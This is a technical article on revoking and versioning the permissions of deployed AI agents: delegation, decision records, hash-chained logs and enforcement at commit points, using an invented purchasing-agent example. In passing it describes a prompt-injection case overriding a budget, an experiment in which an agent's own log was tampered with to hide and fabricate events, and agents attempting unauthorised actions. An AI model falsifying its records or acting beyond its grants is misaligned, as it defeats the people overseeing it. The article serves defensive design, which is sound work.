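# Revoking and changing the permissions of deployed AI agents: policy versions, records and propagation

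## What it means to grant, change and revoke an agent's permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through tools, which are software interfaces that read files, send messages, run code or move money. An agent's permissions determine which of those actions it may take for the person or organisation it works for. When a manager lowers a spending limit, a project ends or a key leaks, somebody writes a new rule or withdraws an old one. By then the agent may be hours into a task it began under the earlier rule, with sub-agents at work and jobs waiting in queues. The change has taken full effect only when nothing can still act on the earlier rule, which may be seconds or hours after somebody recorded the change.

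Computer security has dealt with withdrawn permissions for decades, and most of the vocabulary is older than agents.

### The parts

A principal is anything that can hold a permission, such as a person, organisation, program or agent. A grant is a recorded act by which one principal gives another a permission, with its scope, conditions and duration. An approval is narrower. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines it as an explicit confirmation, from a user or designated reviewer, that permits one sensitive operation or widens a grant. The paper also distinguishes having a tool from having permission to use it. For example, an agent may have a payment tool in its list but no permission to pay anyone.

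A policy is the set of rules that determine which requests are allowed. It is usually written first in ordinary language, and somebody then has to translate it into a form that a machine can evaluate. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the ordinary-language form a natural-language policy and the machine-readable form a digital policy, and warns that the natural-language policy may be too ambiguous to translate easily. A policy version is one fixed, identifiable text of the rules. Without version numbers, nobody can establish which text applied to a given request, such as a payment.

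A decision point evaluates each request against the policy and returns a decision to allow or deny it, and an enforcement point then lets the request through or blocks it. The two can run on different machines. Hu and colleagues describe a company where one central decision service sends its decisions to the enforcement points. In their scheme, the decision depends both on rules and on facts such as who is asking, what they want to access and the time of day, so it can change from allow to deny between two requests even though nobody has edited the policy.

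A credential is a token, key or certificate that an agent presents to show what it may do. It represents an earlier decision but can omit details of that decision. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one approved summary to Alice. The policy records both the recipient and the content, but the system issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service correctly validates this credential and would let the agent send any message to anyone.

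### Delegation, and the case for making it verifiable

Delegation means passing on authority through grants. A manager grants authority to an agent, which may then grant authority to a sub-agent that it starts for part of the work. These grants form a network called the delegation graph.

An online service, such as an airline's booking site, often cannot reliably tell who or what is using it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that such a service should be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that this human has given it the permissions the action needs. Their design builds on OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets users give one online service access to their data on another, and on OpenID Connect, which extends OAuth 2.0 to handle logins. One token carries information about the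 user and another about the agent. The user signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets the scope of the agent's authority. The delegation token should also include conditions for its validity, such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked it.

South and colleagues prefer to have a service enforce an agent's limits rather than rely on the prompt alone. In their example, a user pastes card details into the prompt and asks the agent to keep to a budget when it buys a flight. The budget then holds only if the model behaves reliably and nobody feeds it a contrary instruction through a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit. A model can still translate the user's wishes from ordinary language into structured rules, which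 the user then reviews. Enforcement by a service matters even more when a permission changes, because the owner can lower the limit without the model's cooperation.

A later conference version, *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), reports that OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, stored the user's logins as cookies, which limited the user's ability to withdraw access or audit what the agent had done. The paper also discusses the law of agency. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an agent's acts if a reasonable outsider would believe the agent had authority for them, even if the principal never gave it. An owner who has withdrawn a permission therefore has good reason to want outsiders to be able to find that out.

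South and colleagues acknowledge several objections to their scheme. It adds friction, could entrench the large identity providers and let them observe more, and may be impractical for small developers. Translation from prose into rules may also go wrong. They argue that even an imperfect scheme would improve on present practice. That seems right where present practice is a shared login, but their case rests on argument and examples rather than measurement, and revocation works only at services that check the revocation address. Standards bodies have not settled the matter either. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper, still lists how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys as an open question.

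### The path of one tool call

Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice. The model works from its context, which is the text containing its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the results of earlier calls. If that text mentions a spending limit, the context is the first place on the path to the payment where a permission is stored. The model then generates a proposal, which at this stage is only text giving the name of the payment tool, a payee and an amount.

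The program that runs the model passes the proposal to an enforcement point, which sends a request to a decision point. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard from the OpenID AuthZEN working group, defines the format of this exchange. The request names a subject (here the agent), an action (pay) and a resource (the account), and may include circumstances such as the time. The answer is true or false, with optional further information such as a reason. If the answer is false, the enforcement point must block the proposed action. If it is true, the action may proceed, but the enforcement point may still block it if the answer contains extra information that it cannot interpret.

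In this first check, many decision services keep no state and rely on the enforcement point to send every relevant fact, so their answers can be no more current than those facts. The standard also lets a service answer with only "true", without naming the policy version it used. The decision record, which is the log entry for one allow or deny answer, preserves that version along with the facts behind the answer. If the enforcement point keeps the answer to save time on the next similar request, the system has a second stored permission.

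The program now attaches a credential, itself a stored permission, and sends the payment request to the payment service. The service makes a second check, often in another organisation and against different records. It may confirm that the credential is genuine, unexpired and valid for payments without receiving the current limit. It may then pay at once or schedule the payment for later. A scheduled payment relies on the earlier permission unless the scheduler is built to check again when the job runs.

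Once the payment passes its commit point, usually when it is handed to a bank, the agent's side can no longer withdraw it. The result then returns to the model's context, where a line reporting a successful payment can serve as a precedent for the next one. A new policy version acts directly on the decision point, but it reaches the context, the saved answer, the credential and the scheduled job only if someone has built a way to carry the change to each one.

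### Five acts that go by the name of revocation

An instruction to "cut off the agent" could mean any of five things, including revocation and cancellation. Revocation, in the strict sense, withdraws a grant, so that later requests relying on it are refused. Cancellation is a request that a task stop, and does not by itself withdraw any permission.

| Act | What it achieves | What it can leave running |
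|---|---|---|
| Changing a policy | The decision point judges later requests by the new version | Actions allowed earlier but not yet carried out; saved answers; credentials that carry the old limits |
| Revoking a grant | Later requests that rely on the grant fail wherever a check consults it | The agent itself; work that services accepted earlier; access through a different grant |
| Invalidating a credential | The issuer stops honouring one named token or key | Credentials derived from it; services that rely on a saved check; work already accepted |
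| Cancelling a task | The task's endpoint accepts, or attempts, a request to stop | Sub-tasks, prepared actions and messages already passed on; all of the agent's permissions |
| Ending a process | One running program stops | Remote tasks, timers, queue entries, and credentials held elsewhere |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a case in which an operator tries to stop an agent's work and fails. The agent has placed a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator gets a successful reply to a cancellation request, revokes the agent's original token and sees the local process exit. But the queue had already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a purchase. The Model Context Protocol and A2A, the two main protocols for connecting agents to tools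 and to one another, treat cancellation as cooperative, so a successful reply does not prove that the underlying work has ended.

The opposite error is to stop too much. In the same case, the remote worker also serves a second authority, which has not withdrawn any permissions. Deleting the worker would destroy legitimate work, while leaving it alone could let the first authority's work continue under the second's permissions. Cascading revocation, which follows a withdrawn grant down the delegation graph, has to prevent both outcomes.

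Administrators also have to revoke an agent's access when they retire it. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket advises them to disable the agent's key on each provider's platform, which is much easier if every agent has its own key. Will Pocknell of the integrator Insight points to access that is easier to overlook. An agent with an identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, may have worked in Google's cloud through a setting there that trusts Entra tokens, and administrators have to remove that setting too.

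### Why agents make an old problem harder

Some of the difficulty arises with any delegated access. South and colleagues point out that a key requirement for OAuth 2.0 was to let access continue while the user is away. This is convenient for a calendar application that reads flight bookings, but an agent with the same standing access has far more choice in how to use it.

That choice makes the owner's job harder from the start. In a conventional distributed system, programmers fix in code which component calls which, so an administrator can in principle work out from the code where a permission matters. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent assembles its sequence of calls as it goes, from text that mixes instructions with information it has found. Its plan is often incomplete when the owner grants permissions, so the owner must allow for steps the agent has yet to discover, and tends to have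 more to revoke later.

Agents act quickly, so they can take many actions during even a short delay in updating their permissions. A clerk who hears about a new spending limit ten minutes late might make one wrong payment, while an agent that makes one call a second makes 600 calls in that time.

Delegating to sub-agents can multiply authority as well as spread it. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Together they buy two items, and a service that checks each credential separately will not detect the excess because neither agent exceeds its own limit.

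Zhu and Wang use the word carrier for anything that can preserve, transmit or exercise authority, including child processes, sessions, timers, webhooks (calls that one service makes to another when an event occurs), reservations and retry records. Many of these outlast the program that created them. Agents also keep notes, which can go out of date. A summary from the morning may give a spending limit that has since been lowered, and the model may keep planning around the old one. Such a note confers no permission, but if the enforcement point is missing or out of date, the agent can still make a payment based on it.

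### An invented example: the purchasing agent

In this invented example, a company runs a purchasing agent that makes one tool call a second and pays invoices under a grant from its manager. Policy version 7 allows it to pay invoices of up to $10,000. The rules change twice in one afternoon.

- 13:50: the agent obtains approval for a $6,000 payment, due to go out at 14:10.
- 14:00: policy version 8 takes over from version 7 and lowers the limit to $2,000.
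- 14:20: the agent receives a new access token, valid for one hour.
- 14:29: the agent hands a $1,500 payment to the bank, which has not yet settled it.
- 14:30: the manager revokes the grant to the agent.

At 14:30, a sub-agent that the purchasing agent started is reconciling accounts. The company's audit team has separately authorised the same sub-agent. A data export is also queued to run at 02:00.

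The $6,000 payment was within the limit when it was approved but is three times the limit when it falls due. Which policy version should apply to it, and would the company's records show which one did? How soon after 14:00 does every enforcement point apply the lower limit? The token has fifty minutes left when the manager revokes the grant. Can the agent keep using it until 15:20? Should the reconciling sub-agent stop, continue, or continue with only the audit team's share of its access? If someone shuts down the purchasing agent at 14:31, what happens at 02:00? Can anyone still recall the $1,500? The agent's notes may still list its limit as $10,000, and a replacement agent might inherit those notes.

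The manager will probably want one figure, the exposure window, which is the longest time after the order to revoke at which an action relying on the old permission can still succeed. What evidence would she need to say that the window had closed?

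## What the record of permissions must contain

If an administrator lowers the purchasing agent's limit by overwriting $10,000 with $2,000 on a settings page, nobody can later prove that the $6,000 payment was within the limit when the agent obtained approval for it at 13:50. An append-only record prevents this loss. Every grant, change and revocation adds a new entry, and nobody edits or deletes an earlier one. A revocation entry refers to the grant it revokes. To find the permissions in force at any moment, a program reads the entries in order up to that moment.

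*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling which actions agents may execute, states formally that once a log contains the records r₁ to rₙ, no operation may remove, reorder or alter any of them. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) explain why agents need such a history in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Their example is a procurement agent that manages orders for days or weeks while policies, approvals and delegation paths change. A traditional log would show only that a payment went out. They want auditors to have a record of authorization as a "time-evolving state", linked to the actions that relied on it.

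Software can make tampering visible with hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and changing a single character of the text changes the value. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker that keeps such a chain of a coding agent's requests. If anyone edits, reorders or deletes a record, every later record fails verification. Cutting off the newest records leaves a valid but shorter chain, so somebody has to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. That copy also protects against someone with full control of the database, who could otherwise rewrite the whole chain unnoticed. Kodathala (2026) acknowledges this weakness of his own design in *aiAuthZ*.

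A hash chain cannot detect an event that was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) constructs a case in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, although the mail gateway delivered four. The paper also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who tampered with the log kept by an agent's own software, omitting real events and fabricating others. The hash chain detected none of the 28 changes, while a log kept outside that software exposed all of them. It therefore matters which system writes each entry. In the purchasing example, the service that issues grants should record the grants, the decision point should record its decisions, and the payment service should record what it paid.

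### The fields of each entry

Here are two entries from the purchasing company's record. All the values are invented.

| Field | Grant | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | G-118 | R-31 |
| Issued by | Purchasing manager | Purchasing manager |
| Given to, or withdrawn | Purchasing agent | Grant G-118 |
| Permission | Pay supplier invoices; read purchasing accounts | All of G-118 |
| Conditions | The purchasing policy in force | None |
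| Rests on | G-12, from the company to the manager | The manager's right to withdraw her own grants |
| Onward grants | Allowed, for reading accounts only | End, unless another grant supports them |
| Applies from | 1 September, 09:00:00 | Today, 14:30:00 |
| Applies until | 31 December | No end |
| Recorded at | 31 August, 16:12:40 | Today, 14:30:02 |

The decision record needs more fields, because it links one request to everything the decision depended on. Suppose the agent also pays a $4,000 invoice at 14:00:09, nine seconds after policy version 8 takes effect.

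| Field | Decision record |
|---|---|
| Identifier and time | D-88120, 14:00:09 |
| Requester | Purchasing agent |
| Grant relied on | G-118 |
| Action and arguments | Pay $4,000 to supplier 552 for invoice 7730 |
| Policy version | 7, with the hash of its text |
| Facts used | Supplier 552 is on the approved list; the list dates from 13:30 |
| Answer and rule | Allow, under the invoice-limit rule |
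| Decision point | Payments server B |
| Outcome, added afterwards | Paid at 14:00:10, with the payment service's reference |

Zhao shows that judging whether an agent followed a policy can depend on the grant identifier. In his example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve a grant naming the recipient and attachment of each email before the agent sends it. For one email, the agent's log contains a grant identifier, the server that issued the grant recorded a user's approval four seconds before delivery, and the recipient and attachment hash match in all the logs, so the email met the policy. For another, the agent's log contains only a click on a confirmation in the chat window, and the server's complete log contains no matching grant, so the email broke the policy. A third email has no grant identifier, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao calls this case "undecidable"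 because a grant may have existed.

The record must include the action's arguments, which are easy to leave out. Zhao notes that a draft standard from an IETF working group, the AI Identity Management System, sets seven minimum fields for an audit record and includes the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient. A record showing only that the agent asked to "pay" would be useless for checking a spending limit. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), another IETF draft, goes further than listing arguments. It has the system sign a hash of the exact request it authorised and pair it with a second record containing the hash of the request it sent. If the two hashes differ, the request changed between authorisation and sending.

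Designers disagree about whether the record of decisions should also contain outcomes. *Faramesh* logs only decisions, arguing that an execution log can confirm a payment but cannot show which policy authorised it. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) requires a single record of authorisation and execution, and also asks for an entry when the system refuses a request or passes it to a person. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* writes one entry before an operation runs and another afterwards. Outcomes are essential for revocation because the exposure window depends on which actions succeeded, and an "allow" at 14:29 does not show that the payment went through.

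### Naming a policy version by its content

A version number is only a label, and two administrators working at once might each publish a different text as version 8. A safer identifier comes from the text itself. A program puts the policy into a canonical form, in which differences of layout disappear, and hashes the result:

identifier = H(canonical text)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Adding spaces to the rule `{"action":"pay","limit":2000}` or putting the limit first doesn't change its canonical form, so the identifier stays the same, but changing 2000 to 2001 produces a different identifier. Anyone with a copy of the text can recompute the hash and check it against the one in a decision record.

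Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source decision point, uses this method when it signs bundles, the packages in which it distributes policies and their data. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, the signer reads each JSON or YAML data file, sorts the fields of every object alphabetically and then hashes it. It hashes other files, including the rules, byte by byte, so adding a comment to a rule changes the hash even though every decision stays the same. This error is harmless because it only makes one policy look like two. A bundle also has a revision label, which can be any string the publisher chooses. The documentation's example uses the hash of a commit in Git, a version-control system. This is a good choice because the hash depends on the commit's contents, but the format would also accept the same label, such as "8", for two different bundles.

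The company must keep the text of every policy version for as long as any decision record refers to that version, because a hash is enough to verify the text but not to recover it.

Even the exact text may not explain an answer. Suppose version 7 allows payments only to approved suppliers, and the company removes supplier 552 from its list at 15:00. An auditor who evaluates the $4,000 payment that evening, under the right version but with the current list, will get "deny" for a payment that the decision point correctly allowed. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by treating a decision as a function:

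authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

The decision (D) depends on three inputs: the tool call with its parameters and context (T), a "passport" containing the agent's identity, capabilities and limits (P), and the policy (Π). The same inputs always produce the same decision, since no language model takes part in the evaluation. An auditor therefore needs all three to repeat the decision. But the paper's formal definition of the log entry (L) lists only the agent, tool, parameters, decision, time and a signature, so the auditor would have to find the policy version and the passport's contents somewhere else.

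*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* proposes a workable limit on what a system should keep. The record should contain enough of the state relevant to authorization to recheck the decision using the recorded inputs, without trying to reconstruct the outside world. For the $4,000 payment, it should include the supplier's status and the date of the list, but not the supplier's website or the agent's reasoning about which invoice to pay first.

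### Two clocks

Each policy change has a time when its author intends it to take effect and a time when each system loads it. These times usually differ by seconds. Database designers record a similar pair, called valid time and transaction time.

Version 8 of the policy takes effect at 14:00:00. Payments server B checks for updates every ten to twenty seconds, as in an example configuration in Open Policy Agent's documentation, and loads version 8 at 14:00:17. The agent's $4,000 payment request reaches the server at 14:00:09, after version 8 takes effect but before the server loads it. These times alone don't establish whether the payment was allowed.

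The $4,000 payment was not allowed by the first clock, because the limit had dropped to $2,000 nine seconds earlier. It was allowed by the second clock, because the server had only version 7 and applied it correctly. The company needs both answers. Its finance department has to know that the payment broke the policy, and may want the money back. Its engineers have to know that the rule and the evaluation were sound and that the seventeen-second delay caused the error.

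The record needs both the time a policy version was intended to take effect and the time the server loaded it. Server B would appear to have malfunctioned if only the intended time were recorded. If only the loading time were recorded, the payment would appear proper and finance would never hear of it. The decision record's version field resolves this for one payment. To cover the whole company, each decision point should also write an entry whenever it loads a version or fails to load one. If OPA cannot verify the signature on a new bundle, it keeps using the old one and reports the failure, so a server could still be applying version 7 a week later.

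A correction can apply from a time before it was recorded. Suppose the finance director decides the next morning that the lower limit should have applied from 13:45. She adds an entry with that intended time and a recording time of 09:10. The $6,000 approval at 13:50 now exceeds the corrected limit, although everyone followed the rules that existed then. An auditor can still retrieve both the limit the company now applies to 13:50 and the limit that was on record at 13:50. If she had edited the original entry instead, only the corrected limit would remain, and the person who approved the payment would seem to have ignored it.

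The records can therefore show that the $6,000 payment was approved under version 7 and, if the decision point checked again at 14:10, which version it used. The rule the company adopts for pending actions determines which version should apply to the payment.

### What existing products keep

Three widely available products store different parts of this record. Open Policy Agent (OPA) logs individual decisions (OPA, *Decision Logs*). Identity and Access Management (IAM), the permission system of Amazon's cloud, stores the texts of policies (AWS, *Versioning IAM policies*). PingOne, a hosted identity service, stores the list of changes (Ping Identity, *Authorization policy version history*).

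| Product | What it stores | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Open Policy Agent | For each decision: an identifier, the bundle revision, the input, the result and the time | Administrators can filter out events; OPA drops events above a configured rate |
| AWS | The text of each version of a managed policy | Five versions per customer policy; no versions for inline policies |
| Ping Identity | For each change: the action, the type and name of the object, the time and the user | 100 named and 500 unnamed versions per environment; 7 MB per version |

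Open Policy Agent (OPA) comes closest to the decision record above. It records the policy revision that was active during evaluation and can list which rules succeeded. If a rule fetched a fact from another service, OPA can also store the reply so that an auditor can repeat the decision later. However, if the reply makes the event too large to upload, OPA removes it and sends the rest. The logged input includes a grant identifier only if a programmer made the enforcement point supply one. OPA also returns the decision's identifier to the caller, so the payment service can store it with the payment to link the two records.

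AWS keeps at most five versions of a policy, so an editor must delete an old one before saving a sixth. If a company changes its agent's permissions once a day, the text that applied last Monday could be gone by the following Monday. AWS does not reuse the numbers of deleted versions, so an auditor would at least notice the gap. The version in force is the one an administrator has marked as the default, and an administrator can make an older version the default again without creating a new one. The company therefore also needs a log of the commands that changed the default, because the stored versions don't show which one applied at a given time.

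Ping Identity keeps far more versions and attaches a user's email address to each change. Its history shows when a version was edited but not when an administrator published it to a decision endpoint, which is a separate step. All three products can support a sound record, but the company has to export old policy texts before they disappear, add its own grant identifiers and log when each decision point loads a version.

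### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

The system itself needs this history, as auditors do, once somebody revokes a grant. Until then, it can decide each request from an accurate list of who may do what now. At 14:29, such a list would include the line "sub-agent: may read accounts". At 14:30, the manager revokes the purchasing agent's grant. Whether the line should stay depends on where the sub-agent's permission came from, and the list does not contain that.

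Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, turned this observation into a mathematical result. In their model, a root principal *o*, such as the company, holds every permission from the start. Any principal that holds a permission can grant it to others, and a principal is authorised as long as a path of grants leads to it from *o*. Compare two histories:

- In the first, *o* grants to *u*, and *u* grants to *v*.
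- In the second, *o* grants to *u*, *u* grants to *v*, and *o* also grants directly to *v*.

In the first history, *o* grants access to *u*, and *u* grants it to *v*. The second history has the same grants plus a direct one from *o* to *v*. Both *u* and *v* have access in each case, and a full table of who can reach whom through grants is identical, because *o* already reached *v* through *u*. If *o* then revokes its grant to *u*, *v* loses access in the first history but keeps it in the second. In the second history, *v* has two independent sources of access, so it can lose either one without losing its current access.

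Choi and colleagues define two histories as having the same "residual authorization state" if every possible later sequence of grants, revocations and uses is valid after both or after neither. A system that always decides correctly must be able to distinguish any two histories with different residual states. Let N be the number of principals other than the root, and r the number of separate rights, such as paying and reading.

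Their first theorem gives a lower bound on how many residual states can share one table of who can reach whom. If the principals form a chain in which each grants to the next, everyone already has access. Adding shortcuts, which are grants that skip at least one principal in the chain, doesn't change the table. There are N(N−1)/2 possible shortcuts for each right. If every other grant into principal *j* is later revoked, *j* can still act only if the shortcut from principal *i* to *j* exists. Every selection of shortcuts is therefore a different residual state, so with *r* rights there are at least 2 to the power rN(N−1)/2 of them. With ten principals and one right, that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

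The second theorem states how much memory this requires. If permissions cannot be revoked, a system with N principals and r rights needs on the order of rN bits, one for each principal and right to mark whether access exists. If they can be revoked, it needs on the order of rN² bits, because each principal may hold a right from any of N possible grantors. The requirement is the same whether the system deletes grants whose issuer has lost access or keeps them dormant in case the issuer regains it. Allowing each principal only one grantor per right reduces this to the order of rN log N bits, but then *v* could not hold the same right from two grantors.

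For 100 agents and five rights, the figures are 500 bits without revocation and 50,000 bits with it. The larger amount is about 6 kilobytes, which few companies will notice. The result matters because it shows that no summary of current access can replace the grants that support it. A third theorem shows that if a system retains half the necessary information about a randomly chosen set of shortcuts, it will answer at least 11 per cent of the later test questions wrongly on average, however much it computes.

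Choi and colleagues then tested language models on pairs of episodes like the two histories above. Both episodes in a pair had the same current permissions and ended with the same revocation and question, but the correct answers were opposite. A model got credit only for answering both correctly. Four open-weight models received extracts of the events, limited to 256 tokens (fragments of words). Three of them got 0 of 16 pairs right and one got 2. When the models also received a trusted allow-or-deny decision for the question, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. With a placebo in the same format that contained no information from the real ledger, every model got 0.

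The high scores show only that the models used the trusted decision, which was itself the answer. If the extract lacked the facts that distinguished the two episodes, the low scores are not evidence of bad reasoning. In a further test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the two episodes in each of 32 pairs had identical extracts, so a reader could answer both correctly only by guessing differently on the same text. GPT-5.6 got 0 of 32 pairs right from the extracts and 30 of 32 from the full history.

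In a more demanding test, two models had to maintain their own record. They read the events in eight batches and updated a limited memory after each one, without knowing which question they would be asked. The memory was always large enough to hold the complete ledger of effective grants. Qwen3.6 answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly from its own memory and 94 from an exact ledger. Gemma 4 answered 61 correctly from its own memory and 88 from the ledger. Some of Gemma's memories kept a grant but lost the earlier grant it rested on, which the purchasing company's record lists in its "rests on" field. Without that information, the remaining entry was unusable.

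In the last comparison, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 episodes with only advisory checks, and all eight took effect. In another 128 episodes with an enforcement point, it again attempted eight, and the enforcement point blocked them all. The enforcement point did not improve the model's judgement, and it needed its own correct ledger to block the actions.

The benchmark's episodes are synthetic, its main comparison uses only 16 pairs per model, and each open-weight model ran only once. The theorems assume that a single right covers both using a permission and passing it on, and they leave out groups, prohibitions and time limits, which real policies have. They also give the minimum information needed to decide future requests, which is less than an auditor needs to explain past ones. But the example with *o*, *u* and *v* requires no experiment, and it is enough to show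 that each grant should have its own entry naming the grant it depends on.

### Completeness against privacy and storage

Decision records accumulate quickly, but their basic fields take up little space. An agent that makes one call a second generates 86,400 records a day, which at a kilobyte each take up about 32 gigabytes a year. The data attached to these records requires more resources. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the task, the delegation chain at the time of the call, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the rule that matched. It finds that provenance links, which trace where each piece of information came from, take the most resources to store and search. A company can save space by storing each policy text and supplier list once and putting only its hash in the decision records.

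Protecting privacy is harder because the facts that explain a decision may be personal. Open Policy Agent lets administrators remove or replace chosen fields before a log leaves the server, and it lists the altered fields in the log event so that an auditor knows something is missing. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* stores a hash of the request's parameters alongside a short summary. With a plain hash, someone could recover a parameter that has few possible values, such as an invoice amount, by hashing each value until one matched. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this.

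Kodathala encrypts message content, tool arguments and results. When a person requests erasure, it clears the encrypted content but leaves the row in the chain. If the cleared content included the amount, the auditor can still verify that a decision took place but can no longer check whether it was correct. The purchasing company could avoid most of this conflict between erasure and auditing by dividing the record. It could keep the amount, grant identifier, policy version and answer, which contain little about any individual, and put names, messages and invoice scans in a part it can erase. Zhao similarly advises keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting access and retention.

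Keeping a complete record can also conflict with keeping the service running. Open Policy Agent continues to answer requests when it has to drop log events. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* refuses to run an operation if it cannot first write the authorization record. However, its designers measured its speed without forcing each record to disk, and in that setup a crash could still lose recent entries. Refusing seems right for an agent that pays invoices, because the missing entry might be the only proof of which limit the decision point applied. An agent that reads public web pages thousands of times an hour could reasonably lose a few entries.

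## How a new policy version applies to earlier and pending actions

When policy version 8 takes effect at 14:00, the purchasing agent has already paid some invoices, has approval for a $6,000 payment it has not yet made, and will propose other payments later that afternoon. Version 8 clearly applies to the later proposals, but the completed payments and the approved one are harder cases.

### Completed actions

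Suppose the agent paid a $9,000 invoice at 11:00, when the limit was $10,000. The payment remains proper after the new limit takes effect at 14:00. The agent could not have followed a limit that did not yet exist, and reclassifying old payments under each new version could turn proper payments into violations. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for governing companies' agents, evaluates a live request under the active policy but replays an old request under the version whose hash is in that request's record. *Sintr* (2026), a database design, similarly prevents a later policy change from invalidating a committed write.

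This rule does not excuse the $4,000 payment at 14:00:09, because version 8 had already taken effect.

A review can still deal with the consequences of a proper payment. If the company lowered the limit because it discovered a fraudulent supplier, it may ask for the $9,000 back, warn its finance department, or arrange a credit against a later invoice. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) has engineers declare beforehand whether each type of action is reversible, compensable or irreversible, so that a controller can choose a suitable response. Any correction is a new action under version 8, so the agent could not send $9,000 to the right account to correct a payment to the wrong one.

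### Three rules for pending actions

For the $6,000 payment due at 14:10, the company could keep using the policy version that applied when the task began, apply the latest version at every step, or check the latest version at the commit point, just before the payment service sends the money to the bank.

Letting a task keep the policy version it started with makes the agent's work predictable and consistent. Suppose an order needs a deposit in the morning and the balance in the afternoon. If version 8 blocks the second payment, the company may lose its deposit and receive nothing. But an agent with a week-long task would keep its $10,000 limit all week, and its owner could not change it. Old policies can also expose new data. *ACGreGate* (2018), a framework for access control in databases whose copies can briefly disagree, considers an administrator who restricts access to some data and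 then adds confidential information to it. A request that the system still judges by the old policy can read that information.

Applying the latest version at every step lets the agent discover the lower limit early and change its plan. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) estimates that evaluating up to a few hundred policies adds modest overhead compared with running the model, because the policy engine keeps a short summary of the task instead of rereading its whole history. However, there may be no step between approval and payment, so these checks can miss a policy change made in that interval. In March 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-35648* (2026) described this fault in the agent software OpenClaw, which queued actions for other machines and delivered them without checking whether the policy had become stricter. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, points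 out that the fix checks the policy when OpenClaw delivers the action, but the receiving machine carries it out later.

A check at the commit point catches any earlier policy change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cites a formal version of this rule from the MasuGate system, where the policy state immediately before an action takes effect must be the reason the system permitted it. The disadvantage is that the agent may work for an hour towards a payment that then fails.

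Small changes to the afternoon show how the rules differ.

| What happens to the limit | Starting version | Latest version at each step | Latest version at the commit point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to $2,000 at 14:00 | Payment goes out | Payment fails only if the agent takes a further step | Payment fails |
| Falls to $2,000 at 14:09:59, after the agent's last step | Payment goes out | Payment goes out | Payment fails |
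| Falls to $2,000 at 14:00 and returns to $10,000 at 14:05 | Payment goes out | Payment fails only if the agent takes a step in those five minutes | Payment goes out, unless the change ended the approval |

The check at the commit point is the essential one, and checks at each step give useful early warning. To protect work in progress, the company can write an exception into the new version, for example that payments approved before 14:00 may go out until 17:00. Bhadane and colleagues propose a controller that follows such transition rules and pauses a case if the rules assign it to neither version.

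Version 8 contains no such exception, so the payment service should refuse the $6,000 payment at 14:10. The approval does not change this, because whoever gave it confirmed a payment within a $10,000 limit and did not grant an exception to a $2,000 limit. The manager can still grant that exception.

Refusing an outdated action does not produce the right one, so the agent also needs to learn the new rule and propose again. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested this with 240 evaluations in each condition, including 120 in which the current policy authorised an action. The system supplied all 120 actions when it reread the policy before proposing, and none in the two conditions that relied on stale proposals. A version check can also be too strict. In another comparison, adding one after rereading eliminated wrong actions but let through only 83 of the 120 authorised ones.

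### What an approval should specify

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, in which an agent product did something its approval did not cover. In five of them, something changed after the approval. In one of these, a user approved running a script and somebody rewrote the script before it ran. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the approval covered less than the product carried out. Cursor, for example, displayed a command for approval without some of its arguments. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are no guide to how common the fault is, but they do indicate what an approval has to include. For the $6,000 payment, it could look like this:

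| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action and arguments | Pay $6,000 to supplier 310 for invoice 7702 | Paying a different supplier or amount |
| Facts relied on | Supplier 310 is on the approved list; hash of the invoice | Paying after somebody removes the supplier or alters the invoice |
| Policy version | 7, with the hash of its text | Relying on a limit that has since changed |
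| Expiry | 14:15 | Using the approval days later |
| Number of uses | One | Paying twice |

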